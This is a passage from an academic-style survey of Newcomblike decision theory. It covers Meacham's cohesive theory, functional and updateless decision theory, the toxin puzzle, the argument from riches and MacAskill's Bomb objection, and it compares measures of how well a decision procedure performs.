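Meacham rejects the principle. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem. A theory that leads her to disaster when she can't bind herself isn't excused because she would do well if she could. He accepts a weaker claim, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. This does not help CDT or EDT, because he can describe a rule that avoids the disaster without binding. An agent who follows it does whatever she would have bound herself to do if she could.

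Meacham first called this rule "committal" decision theory and later "cohesive" decision theory. It ranks strategies by the following formula, which Greene quotes from the version published in 2010:

CoEU(CS) = ic(w₁ : CS) × u(w₁) + … + ic(wₙ : CS) × u(wₙ)

- CS is a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an available act to every decision problem the agent might face. It is a policy in the sense of the previous section, covering her whole life.
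- w₁ to wₙ are the possible worlds, which are complete ways things might turn out.
- u(w₁) is how much utility the agent assigns to the first world.
- ic stands for her *initial* credences. Meacham suggests that these might be the first credences she ever had, or the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence at all, which philosophers call "ur-priors".
- ic(w₁ : CS) is her initial credence that the first world is actual, on the supposition that she follows the strategy. The colon leaves open whether she should suppose this in the evidential or the causal way.

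CoEU is the strategy's "cohesive expected utility". The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. This is evaluation from the prior, because her observations don't affect the scores. Her observations still affect what she does, since a strategy can include "take an umbrella if the forecast is for rain". She needs no more foresight or willpower than CDT and EDT require. The hitchhiker who wakes up in the city can work out what she would have committed herself to, even though she never had the chance to commit.

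People often asked Meacham why an agent should follow her initial credences when she now knows more. He replies that this begs the question. If the point is that she should maximize expected utility by her current credences, it presupposes the standard theory. He admits that his rule has odd results. For example, suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rule she should go, even though she expects to drink.

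How the theory handles Newcomb's problem depends on how we read the colon. If we read it evidentially, a one-boxing strategy is evidence of a full box, so the agent takes one box, even when both are transparent. She also pays the driver. But Greene objects that not smoking is then evidence of not having the lesion, so the agent gives up smoking for no benefit. If we read the colon causally, she smokes, but it is no longer clear that she takes one box.

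The problem with the causal reading is that the best strategy depends on when the agent adopts it. Greene imagines a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent who binds herself to one-boxing before noon would probably cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, but if she does so after noon, she only loses $1,000. An agent who sets aside all her evidence doesn't know the date. Let r be her initial credence that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, committing to one box gains her about $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses her $1,000 if it has already been made. She should commit only if r × 999,000 > (1 − r) × 1,000, or r > 0.001.

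Greene doubts that anyone could say what r should be. Even if someone could, the agent's choice shouldn't depend on it. If the prediction came nearer the start of the period in which the agent might be living, r would be lower and the theory could recommend taking two boxes. Yet agents who adopted a one-boxing theory before the prediction would still do better. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty because it doesn't depend on causation or time.

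### How functional decision theory works

Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to show how two results can match without either affecting the other and without coincidence. If one calculator shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, any other working calculator will show the same, however far away it is, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two results "subjunctively depend" on that function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the colour of the other.

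A predictor with an accurate model of how an agent reasons is like a second calculator, because the prediction and the choice both depend on what her decision function returns. A lesion that causes cancer doesn't compute anything about her choice, so it is more like the calculator's colour.

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in the same notation, which makes the difference easier to see:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
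- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the payoff, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition written after the bar. OBS = x means that the agent has observed x. P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. The operation "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest unchanged.

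A CDT agent treats her choice as setting her physical act, which doesn't cause the prediction, so she holds the prediction fixed when she compares her options. An FDT agent treats her choice as setting the output of her decision function. The prediction depends on that output, so it changes along with her act, and she holds fixed only what doesn't depend on the output, such as whether she has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, her two options get the same scores as under EDT, and she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes.

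FDT's calculation does not take timing into account, so an FDT agent takes one box even if nobody warned her and even if the predictor modelled her reasoning before she was born. This solves the problems that Greene found in McClennen's and Meacham's theories, but it goes further than his own argument, which did not support one-boxing when the prediction was made before the agent could adopt a theory.

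The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who sees that the opaque box is full takes this as given when she compares her options. An FDT agent uses what she sees to identify which output she is setting: the one her function returns when she sees a full box. She allows that she might not have seen a full box if that output were different.

Suppose the predictor fills the box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that both boxes are full, and that it is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that she would take the $1,000 if she found the other box empty.

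- If her function returns "one box" on seeing a full box, she gets 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 on average.
- If it returns "both boxes", she gets $11,000 on average, as in the ordinary problem.

So she leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem in a different setting. If rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the driver misjudges both honest and dishonest people 1% of the time, the output "pay" scores 0.99 × 999,000 = $989,010 and "keep the money" scores 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to the vividness of the desert or a sense of owing the driver.

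They apply the same reasoning to blackmail. A blackmailer has information whose publication would cost the agent $1,000,000 and would hurt the blackmailer too. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish it unless the agent pays $1,000, but runs the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once they get the blackmail letter, so they are attractive targets. An FDT agent compares the average costs of two outputs of her decision procedure, paying and refusing. Paying costs her $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. So she refuses, even after she gets the letter and knows that the blackmailer mispredicted her. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

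Gauthier's later view gives a different answer for the unlucky agent, because she would have been better off if she had never committed to refusing. FDT keeps the harder conclusion that Gauthier abandoned in the coconut case. Critics of FDT have built examples around this conclusion, including Bomb, in which an FDT agent knowingly takes a box containing a live bomb, and Procreation, in which she has children, though they make her miserable, because her father faced the same choice. A more technical difficulty is that the agent must reason about what would be true if a function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to do this.

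### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai had proposed a close relative of FDT eight years earlier on LessWrong, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagines the agent as a program, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and observations and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the world is, so it considers several, and it chooses the Y that maximizes

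the sum of P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩)

Each E is a history of how one of these programs might run. U is the utility of a combination of histories, and P_Y is the probability of that combination if S returns Y on input X. The sum covers all the combinations. Dai's agent holds fixed whatever does not logically depend on the output of S. It also never rules out a possible world because of what it has observed, which is why the theory was later called "updateless".

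Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on the forum a few months earlier, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent with $100 meets a reliable predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The question is whether she should pay once the coin has landed heads.

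With a perfect predictor, an agent who pays on heads ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses always has $100. If the predictor is fallible but equally accurate about both kinds of agent, paying is better on average when the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. So an updateless agent pays, although she knows that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return. CDT and EDT agents refuse, but as the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. Gauthier's later view also permits refusal, since after heads the agent would be better off if she had never agreed to pay. Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" decision theory (2010), like FDT, treats a choice as the output of a computation, but its followers update on what they see and therefore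 also refuse.

Dai uses an example to argue that an agent who never updates can still learn. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and she gets a score for accuracy. Her best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is 1/2 for the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 for the second. An ordinary updating agent would give the same answers. The non-updating agent's answer after a red first ball has no effect on her score in the cases where the first ball was white, so she can ignore those cases. In counterfactual mugging she can't ignore tails after seeing heads, because her payoff in tails depends on what she would do after heads.

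An example from the LessWrong thread *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* shows a flaw in Dai's first version. An agent wakes up in a room that is either red or blue and presses button A or button B. A predictor works out which button she would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and she wins $100 if it differs from the one she pressed. Suppose the room is red. If she considers only what to press in a red room, A and B look equally good to her, since she doesn't know what she would do in a blue one. She might break the tie alphabetically and press A. But she would do the same in a blue room, so she wins nothing.

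She needs to choose for both rooms at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the corrected formula:

EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world-programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping, f\*, before considering any input, and then returns f\*(X) when she receives input X. In the example, she compares four mappings and picks one of the two that assign different buttons to the two colours.

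Like Meacham's formula, this one has the agent score whole policies from the prior and then look up what the best one requires. Dai's version replaces Meacham's choice between causal and evidential supposition with a judgement about what logically follows from her being an agent who implements f. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have FDT agents choose policies. They used single acts in their paper because they thought the difference mattered only in some problems with several agents, although the coloured rooms seem to show that it can matter for one agent and a predictor. Soares explains in a comment in the same thread that they avoided the name "updateless" partly because Dai did not endorse their use of causal-style diagrams.

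### The toxin puzzle

All of these theories hold that if a plan is good, it is rational to carry it out. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) challenges this inference. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by the morning, and she may keep it whether or not she drinks.

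At midnight, the agent can foresee that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she will find it hard to form the intention to drink it, because a person can't intend to do something just because the intention would be profitable. She also needs a reason to do it.

Gauthier's treatment of the farmer suggests that she has such a reason. The best course she can choose is to form the intention and then drink, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. A resolute chooser would also drink. On FDT, the answer depends on how the scanner works. If it predicts what her decision function will return tomorrow, her payment depends on that output, and she should drink. If it detects only a state of mind that is independent of what she will later do, she should take the money and not drink.

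Gauthier considers an opponent who thinks the weight of a reason can change. At midnight, the value of the whole plan would be her strongest reason, so she could form the intention to drink. In the afternoon, the illness would matter more, so she could abandon that intention. Gauthier answers that she knows at midnight how she will weigh her reasons in the afternoon, and that if she expects to decide against drinking, she doesn't intend to drink.

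Michael Bratman, whose work on intentions Greene counts among the success-first approaches, agrees that the agent with the toxin cannot plan to change her mind, but he concludes that drinking it would be irrational. He thinks that planning agents like us have good reason not to keep reconsidering our plans, within limits. One test is whether the agent would later regret having followed the plan. Someone who has to perform after dinner may plan to drink only one glass of wine. When the waiter offers a second, she would like to accept, but she knows that by the end of the evening she will be glad she refused. Drinking the toxin fails this test, because the agent can expect to spend the next day wishing she had not drunk it. Bratman thinks that a rational agent who sees this clearly cannot form the intention to drink by ordinary deliberation, however much it would pay.

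This test also seems to count against the hitchhiker. If she cares only about money and survival, then the day after paying she can think that she would have $1,000 more if she had kept it. But this assumes that she would still have been in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this kind of regret already relies on CDT's counterfactuals, which change the agent's act but not the output of her decision function. When an FDT agent imagines having kept the money, she imagines that the driver probably left her in the desert, so she has nothing to regret. Bratman's test therefore gives a causal theorist a principled way to distinguish good plans from good acts, but it won't persuade someone who rejects the causal theorist's comparison.

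*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests keeping the recommendations of these theories while giving up the claim that they come from decision theory. An agent who pays the driver would be doing something like cooperating with her past self, which would be a separate consideration from whether paying now has the best results. This is a natural description of a hitchhiker who made a promise in the desert, but less so of one who was unconscious when the driver found her, since her past self made no commitment to honour.

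## What it means for a procedure to perform well

Gauthier, Greene, and Yudkowsky and Soares each support their theory by claiming that agents who follow it do better than agents who follow CDT. This claim is hard to assess without a measure of success. A hitchhiker who would pay the driver is more likely to get out of the desert than one who would not, but if both reach town, the one who refuses to pay ends up $1,000 richer.

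### The argument from riches

The claim began as the one-boxers' taunt, "Why ain'cha rich?" The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned it into an argument in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012). Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives the steps, which are roughly these:

1. On average, one-boxers get more than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem.
2. Everyone can see this in advance, including two-boxers.
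3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to a foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box, but their first step is about averages over many people, while the conclusion is about what one person should do. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers two ways to get from the averages to the conclusion. One is to add the premise that an option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return, meaning the average return to people who choose it. This begs the question, because the evidential formula calculates expected return in this sense. The other is to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer, and the best explanation might be that EDT gives them better advice.

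Lewis's rival explanation is that the predictor reserved the riches for people it expected to choose irrationally. He took this from Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978), but preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" these people, because "reward" suggests that the choice causes the payout.

Wells supports this reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the opaque box contains the million if an observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes. Two agents play every month: a blue-eyed agent who takes only the opaque box and a green-eyed agent who takes both. The blue-eyed agent becomes far richer because he has better opportunities, even though he gives up $1,000 a month for nothing. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies on a brain scan, and that one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers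 lack. In his view, this property, like blue eyes, gets people better opportunities, and their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

Greene's experiment works differently in the two games. If an experimenter assigned theories to people before the observer looked at them, nobody's eyes would change colour, and the two-boxers would end up $1,000 ahead. If she assigned theories before a brain scan, the theories might well affect what the scan found. Wells counts both eye colour and brain state as circumstances because the agent can't control either when she chooses. So the analogy works for someone who already thinks we should judge what the agent does with the boxes in front of her.

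### Games in which EDT agents end up poorer

If the argument from riches is sound, it should not also count against EDT, but it seems to in a case Frank Arntzenius offered in 2008. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, will play a long series of games, and the Yankees will win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

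An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. She averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70 per game. According to Arntzenius, a CDT agent ignores the predictor, because her bet has no effect on who wins the game. She always bets on the Yankees and averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70.

Ahmed and Price called the example subtly incoherent. Wells explains that the argument mixes two points of view. Before the predictor speaks, the agent expects to lose money by betting on the Red Sox, and EDT tells her to bet on the Yankees. After the predictor speaks, EDT tells her to bet on the Red Sox, but by then she expects that bet to do better. People who bet on the Red Sox win more than Yankees bettors who were also told they would win, and lose less than Yankees bettors who were also told they would lose.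 They do worse overall only because nine times out of ten they are told they will lose.

Wells adds that a CDT agent can't count on her 70 cents either. Suppose she expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that she will lose. She should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which gives her a reason to switch.

Wells designed a game of his own to avoid these problems. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000. Taking it for free earns $1,000 on average, and buying it loses $2,000. A predictor has also guessed whether she will buy the box, and has set a light accordingly:

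- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light.

The agent can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an EDT agent who buys the box is certain to gain $3,000. The predictor must have expected her to buy, and the light would then be off if the box held the invoice, so it must hold the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is only two-thirds likely and she expects to gain about $2,667. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by buying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free. She therefore buys the box whether the light is on or off, and loses $2,000 on average. Because she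 can foresee this, she pays $2,000 not to look at the light, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and makes $1,000 on average. Since a fair coin determined what was in the box, better opportunities can't explain the CDT agent's better result.

According to Weatherson, Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is unfair because the two agents expect different things of their later selves at the first stage. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, they undermine the original argument too.

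Weatherson gives a further example that doesn't depend on what the agent expects of herself. A fair coin lands where the agent can see it but a demon can't. The agent says "up" or "down", and the demon guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say after heads and what she would say after tails. If the prediction is no help, the demon guesses at random. After heads, "up" pays her 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if it guesses tails, while "down" pays nothing, so everyone says "up". After tails, her expected payoffs are these:

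| | Demon expected "up" after tails | Demon expected "down" after tails |
|---|---|---|
| She says "up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "down" | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent compares 34 with 44 and says "down". As a result, what she says always reveals how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Causal theorists disagree about such tables. Under Gallow's version of CDT, she should add up each row and say "up", because its total is 74 and the total for "down" is 66. An agent who always says "up" reveals nothing to the demon and averages 127.

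If we replace the 400 with a number below 60, EDT agents do better again, although neither theory's advice after tails depends on that number. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use the argument from riches, not that EDT is false. He suspects the same is true of any theory whose advice depends only on what can still happen, but leaves open whether FDT's defenders can use the argument. An agent who scores whole policies from the prior would at least take the number into account. She would always say "up" when it was above 60, and would say "down" after tails when it was below.

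### Who faces the same choice

We can learn about people's choices by comparing their wealth only if they faced the same decision problem. In a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that people who fly first class are mostly rich, which is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. He distinguishes three views about what makes two decision problems the same.

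Ahmed thinks that two agents face the same choice if they have the same information. On this view, an agent who sees a million dollars in a transparent box and one who sees an empty box face different choices, so the difference in their wealth isn't evidence about which is more rational. Two agents in front of closed boxes do face the same choice, and one-boxers do better in it. Schwarz thinks that two agents face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. By that standard, two-boxers do better by $1,000. Defenders of FDT seem to count all the agents in a transparent Newcomb problem as facing the same choice, whatever they see, and by that standard FDT agents do better than both CDT and EDT agents.

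Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his own view, but he thinks nobody else has one either. Ahmed's rule judges agents by the payoff they can expect at the time of choice, calculated with conditional probabilities, so it has EDT built in. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Bales also concludes that the argument from riches ends in deadlock.

The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue tries to make the comparison fairer by taking the long run that one player expects and asking how the other's choice would have done in it. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a two-boxer finds a full box 10% of the time and averages $101,000. One-boxing would have averaged $100,000 with the same boxes. In the one-boxer's long run, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing would have averaged $901,000, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in both cases.

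However, every option can be irrational under this method. Suppose the players must choose between a black door and a white door, and there is $100 behind whichever one the predictor thinks they won't choose. The predictor is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses black makes $20 on average, but would have averaged $80 by choosing white in the same games. Someone who always chooses white would likewise have done better with black, so both choices are irrational under the proposal. The two-boxer therefore has to revise it, which leads her to measure the wealth that agents create instead of the wealth they have.

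### Four measures applied to the hitchhiker

The hitchhiker's problem shows how much the choice of measure matters. The driver is again 99% accurate, and death scores −1,000,000, paying scores −1,000, and getting home without paying scores 0.

- Policy of paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
- Policy of refusing: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

The policy of paying is better by 979,010.

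If we measure success by *payoff in the situation she is in*, she does better by refusing to pay. Once she is in town, paying gets her −1,000 and refusing gets her 0.

The *average payoff of a theory's followers* depends on which followers we count. Suppose 100 people who would pay and 100 who would refuse each meet a driver in the desert. About 99 of the payers and one of the refusers reach the cash machine in town. If we count all 200 people, the payers do far better on average. If we count only those who reach the cash machine, the refusers do better, because the one who got there keeps his money and we leave out the 99 who died.

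*Lifetime payoff* also includes everything else that happens to the agent. If she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever being stranded like this, being willing to pay is worth about $98 to her beforehand. If the same trait cost her more than that in the rest of her life, perhaps because people exploited it, she would be better off without it.

*Evaluation from the prior* scores each policy by its expected payoff before the agent has observed which situation she is in. Here it gives −10,990 for paying and −990,000 for refusing, the same as the averages over all 200 people, because her beliefs about the driver are accurate. The two measures can differ if her beliefs are wrong. For example, if the driver actually rescues everybody, refusers do better on average, but paying still scores higher from the prior.

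*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) collects passages in which Yudkowsky and Soares seem to use different measures of performance. They write about how much utility FDT agents get, about averages over repeated encounters with one problem, and about what agents can expect, without saying when they expect it. MacAskill thinks they most often mean lifetime payoff, but the best theory by that measure depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if he knew what a long-dead predictor had put in the boxes, he would hope that his daughter followed CDT and took both.

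Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, makes a similar complaint. Someone who has received a blackmailer's letter does better by paying, although people known to refuse get fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer trying to build a successful agent should consider both facts. In a later comment, he agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he prefers to ask which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, *however those problems came about*. By that measure CDT usually wins, since FDT agents get no credit for rarely receiving the letter. Schwarz says he can't prove that his test is better.

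Abram Demski, a defender of FDT, told MacAskill that a procedure's performance was meant to be judged from the prior. MacAskill found it striking that the FDT paper did not mention this, and he offered a counterexample. Suppose he once thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. He should obviously choose hummus now, even though avocado looked better from his prior.

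Demski answers that the prior is used to score policies, and that a policy can depend on what the agent learns, as in Dai's urn example. The policy "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" scores higher than "always choose avocado", and under it MacAskill chooses hummus.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. She can see a live bomb in Left, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying that it expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

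CDT and EDT both recommend that she pay the $100. FDT recommends that she take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill thinks that this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends, and that it violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, which other writers call "Don't Make Things Worse", an agent who is certain which state she is in and what each option would bring her should choose the option that is best for her. Some people think that nobody should be completely certain of any fact about the world, but MacAskill says that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

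Evaluation from the prior favours Left by an enormous margin. A policy of taking Right costs $100. A policy of taking Left costs D × 10⁻²⁴, where D is the number of dollars that burning to death counts for. Left is therefore better if

D × 10⁻²⁴ < 100, or D < 10²⁶.

If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as it was for the hitchhiker, a policy of taking Left costs a billionth of a billionth of a dollar on average. FDT recommends against Left, as MacAskill does, only if burning to death is worse for the agent than losing $10²⁶, or if no amount of money could make up for it.

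One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts our judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, and their refusal would have nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. But under FDT, an agent who can see the fine in Left should still take Left, and it is still hard to see what she gains by doing so.

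Several other commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs can't be right, since it also forbids paying the driver. The hitchhiker at the cash machine knows that she is safe and what each option would cost her. Anyone who is sure that the hitchhiker should pay has to give up the principle or find a relevant difference between her case and Bomb. One difference is that the hitchhiker is better off than she would have been without her policy, while the agent in Bomb is about to die because of hers. Gauthier's later view relies on this difference, but it doesn't affect evaluation from the prior.

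### How the agent came to be there

Demski accepts FDT's verdict on Bomb. He compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The gambler can complain that the bet looks foolish now that she knows the result, but it was still a good bet. Another defender, Vaniver, makes the same point about people who boarded a plane that crashed.

Demski also argues more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to get into it. He calls this the problem's *construction* and thinks we should judge agents by how well they cope with the whole of it. In Bomb, the construction is the predictor's simulation, followed by its decision about whether to plant a bomb. Nearly everyone disposed to take Left finds an empty box. If MacAskill had described only a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, with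 no predictor, an agent following FDT would pay. Demski considers these different problems, but for CDT and EDT they are the same.

The obvious reply is that the agent already knows which situation she is in. Schwarz makes this point about blackmail, saying that the agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 to walk away. A critic can say of her, as Chappell said of Joe, that her policy was good to have but foolish to act on.

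Under Demski's measure, the right choice also depends on facts the agent may not know. One commenter agreed with MacAskill about taking Right, but on the grounds that an agent in this position is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have met its one mistake in a trillion trillion. Suppose the prior probability is h that someone puts a bomb in Left whatever the agent is disposed to do, and that death counts as a loss of D dollars. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about h × D, so it is better than paying $100 only if h is below 100/D. If D is $1,000,000, h must be below 1 in 10,000. If D is $10 billion, h must be below 1 in 100 million. Few people could be that confident about a stranger's note, so under FDT a real person should probably take Right. If MacAskill stipulates that the agent is certain about the predictor, this argument no longer applies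 and the disagreement of principle returns.

The story also leaves open what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the prediction depends only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. She can then take Left when it is empty and Right when it has a bomb in it, and another commenter points out that an updateless agent would do that. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, someone who sees a bomb may herself be the simulation. A selfish person could reason that she should take Right, because taking Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation she will stop existing whatever she chooses. The commenter notes that updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark any person in them as "me". Another commenter answers that even a selfish person would commit herself to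 taking Left if she could do so before opening her eyes.

LessWrong posts such as *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) continued the argument over MacAskill's essay. A July 2026 proposal treats FDT's recommendations as a matter of commitment instead of decision theory. This would not obviously help with Bomb, since the agent never promised anyone that she would take Left.

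### Where the prior comes from

Evaluation from the prior requires probabilities, which the story supplies in puzzles like Bomb but which agents otherwise have to supply themselves. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that we can't find out which beliefs to have or which decision theory to follow by asking which ones win. It considers four things that "winning" might mean.

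Performing well might mean avoiding plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Standard arguments show that an agent who avoids such plans behaves *as if* she were maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities and utilities. They don't show which probabilities she should have, or even that she should consult probabilities when making decisions. One commenter objected that nobody thinks this requirement settles every choice. Clifton and DiGiovanni replied that they had often heard people appeal to performance as if it settled such questions.

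"Winning" might instead mean getting good results in the long run. Some learning methods come to perform about as well as the best available strategy, given enough attempts, but the agent must be able to see her results and try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni are concerned with decisions about advanced AI and the distant future, where people may never observe the most important results and may not get a second attempt.

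The same difficulty affects a third proposal, that we should use whatever has worked in the past. A good record is evidence about a new problem only if similar causes are at work there, and the record alone can't show that they are. The last proposal is that a theory is good if it recommends what already seems right to us. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this gives up on judging choices by their consequences.

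They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than their results. One of their examples is Occam's razor, the principle of giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. Defending Occam's razor by its success so far is circular, as they note, citing Yudkowsky. The hypothesis that it worked until yesterday and will now stop working fits the evidence equally well, and we dismiss that hypothesis because it is less simple.

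## Which problems belong in the test

People who agree on how to measure performance can still disagree about which procedure performs best, because they may have different problems in mind. For any decision theory, one can describe a world that treats its followers badly. Schwarz imagines someone who gives FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options but offers CDT agents excellent ones. An engineer building an agent for that world would be wise not to make it follow FDT.

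A world that favours a bad theory is just as easy to describe. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which an agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would usually do badly, but they would do well if a reliable predictor rewarded exactly the people who used it. Many causal theorists think the riches of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem likewise show only that the predictor rewards them, not that one-boxing is rational. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compares their view of the problem to a story in which a superintelligence rewards people who believe that the sky is green.

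Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of explanation when we already know that a theory is bad. Alphabetical decision theory gives bad answers to most other problems, so a single success shouldn't impress anyone. But a critic can't dismiss a new theory this way without assuming that its advice is irrational, which is the point in dispute. They also argue, as Greene does, that the cases differ, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards a choice and not a way of deciding. For this reply to work in general, they need an account of which problems are a fair test.

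### Three conditions on problems

Yudkowsky calls a problem *action-determined* if the agent's payoff depends only on the act she performs. He calls it *decision-determined* if, roughly, the payoff depends on what she decides or would decide, and not on how she reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the payoff also depends on a prediction of her choice. A problem that gives her a prize for believing that the sky is green is in neither class, because the payoff depends on her belief.

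He also argues, using only CDT's own standards, that Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. A CDT agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but she would decline to bind herself never to smoke, because abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer. So even a CDT agent can see that a prediction responds to her future choice in a way that a lesion doesn't. After the prediction, though, she has no more reason to bind herself in one case than in the other.

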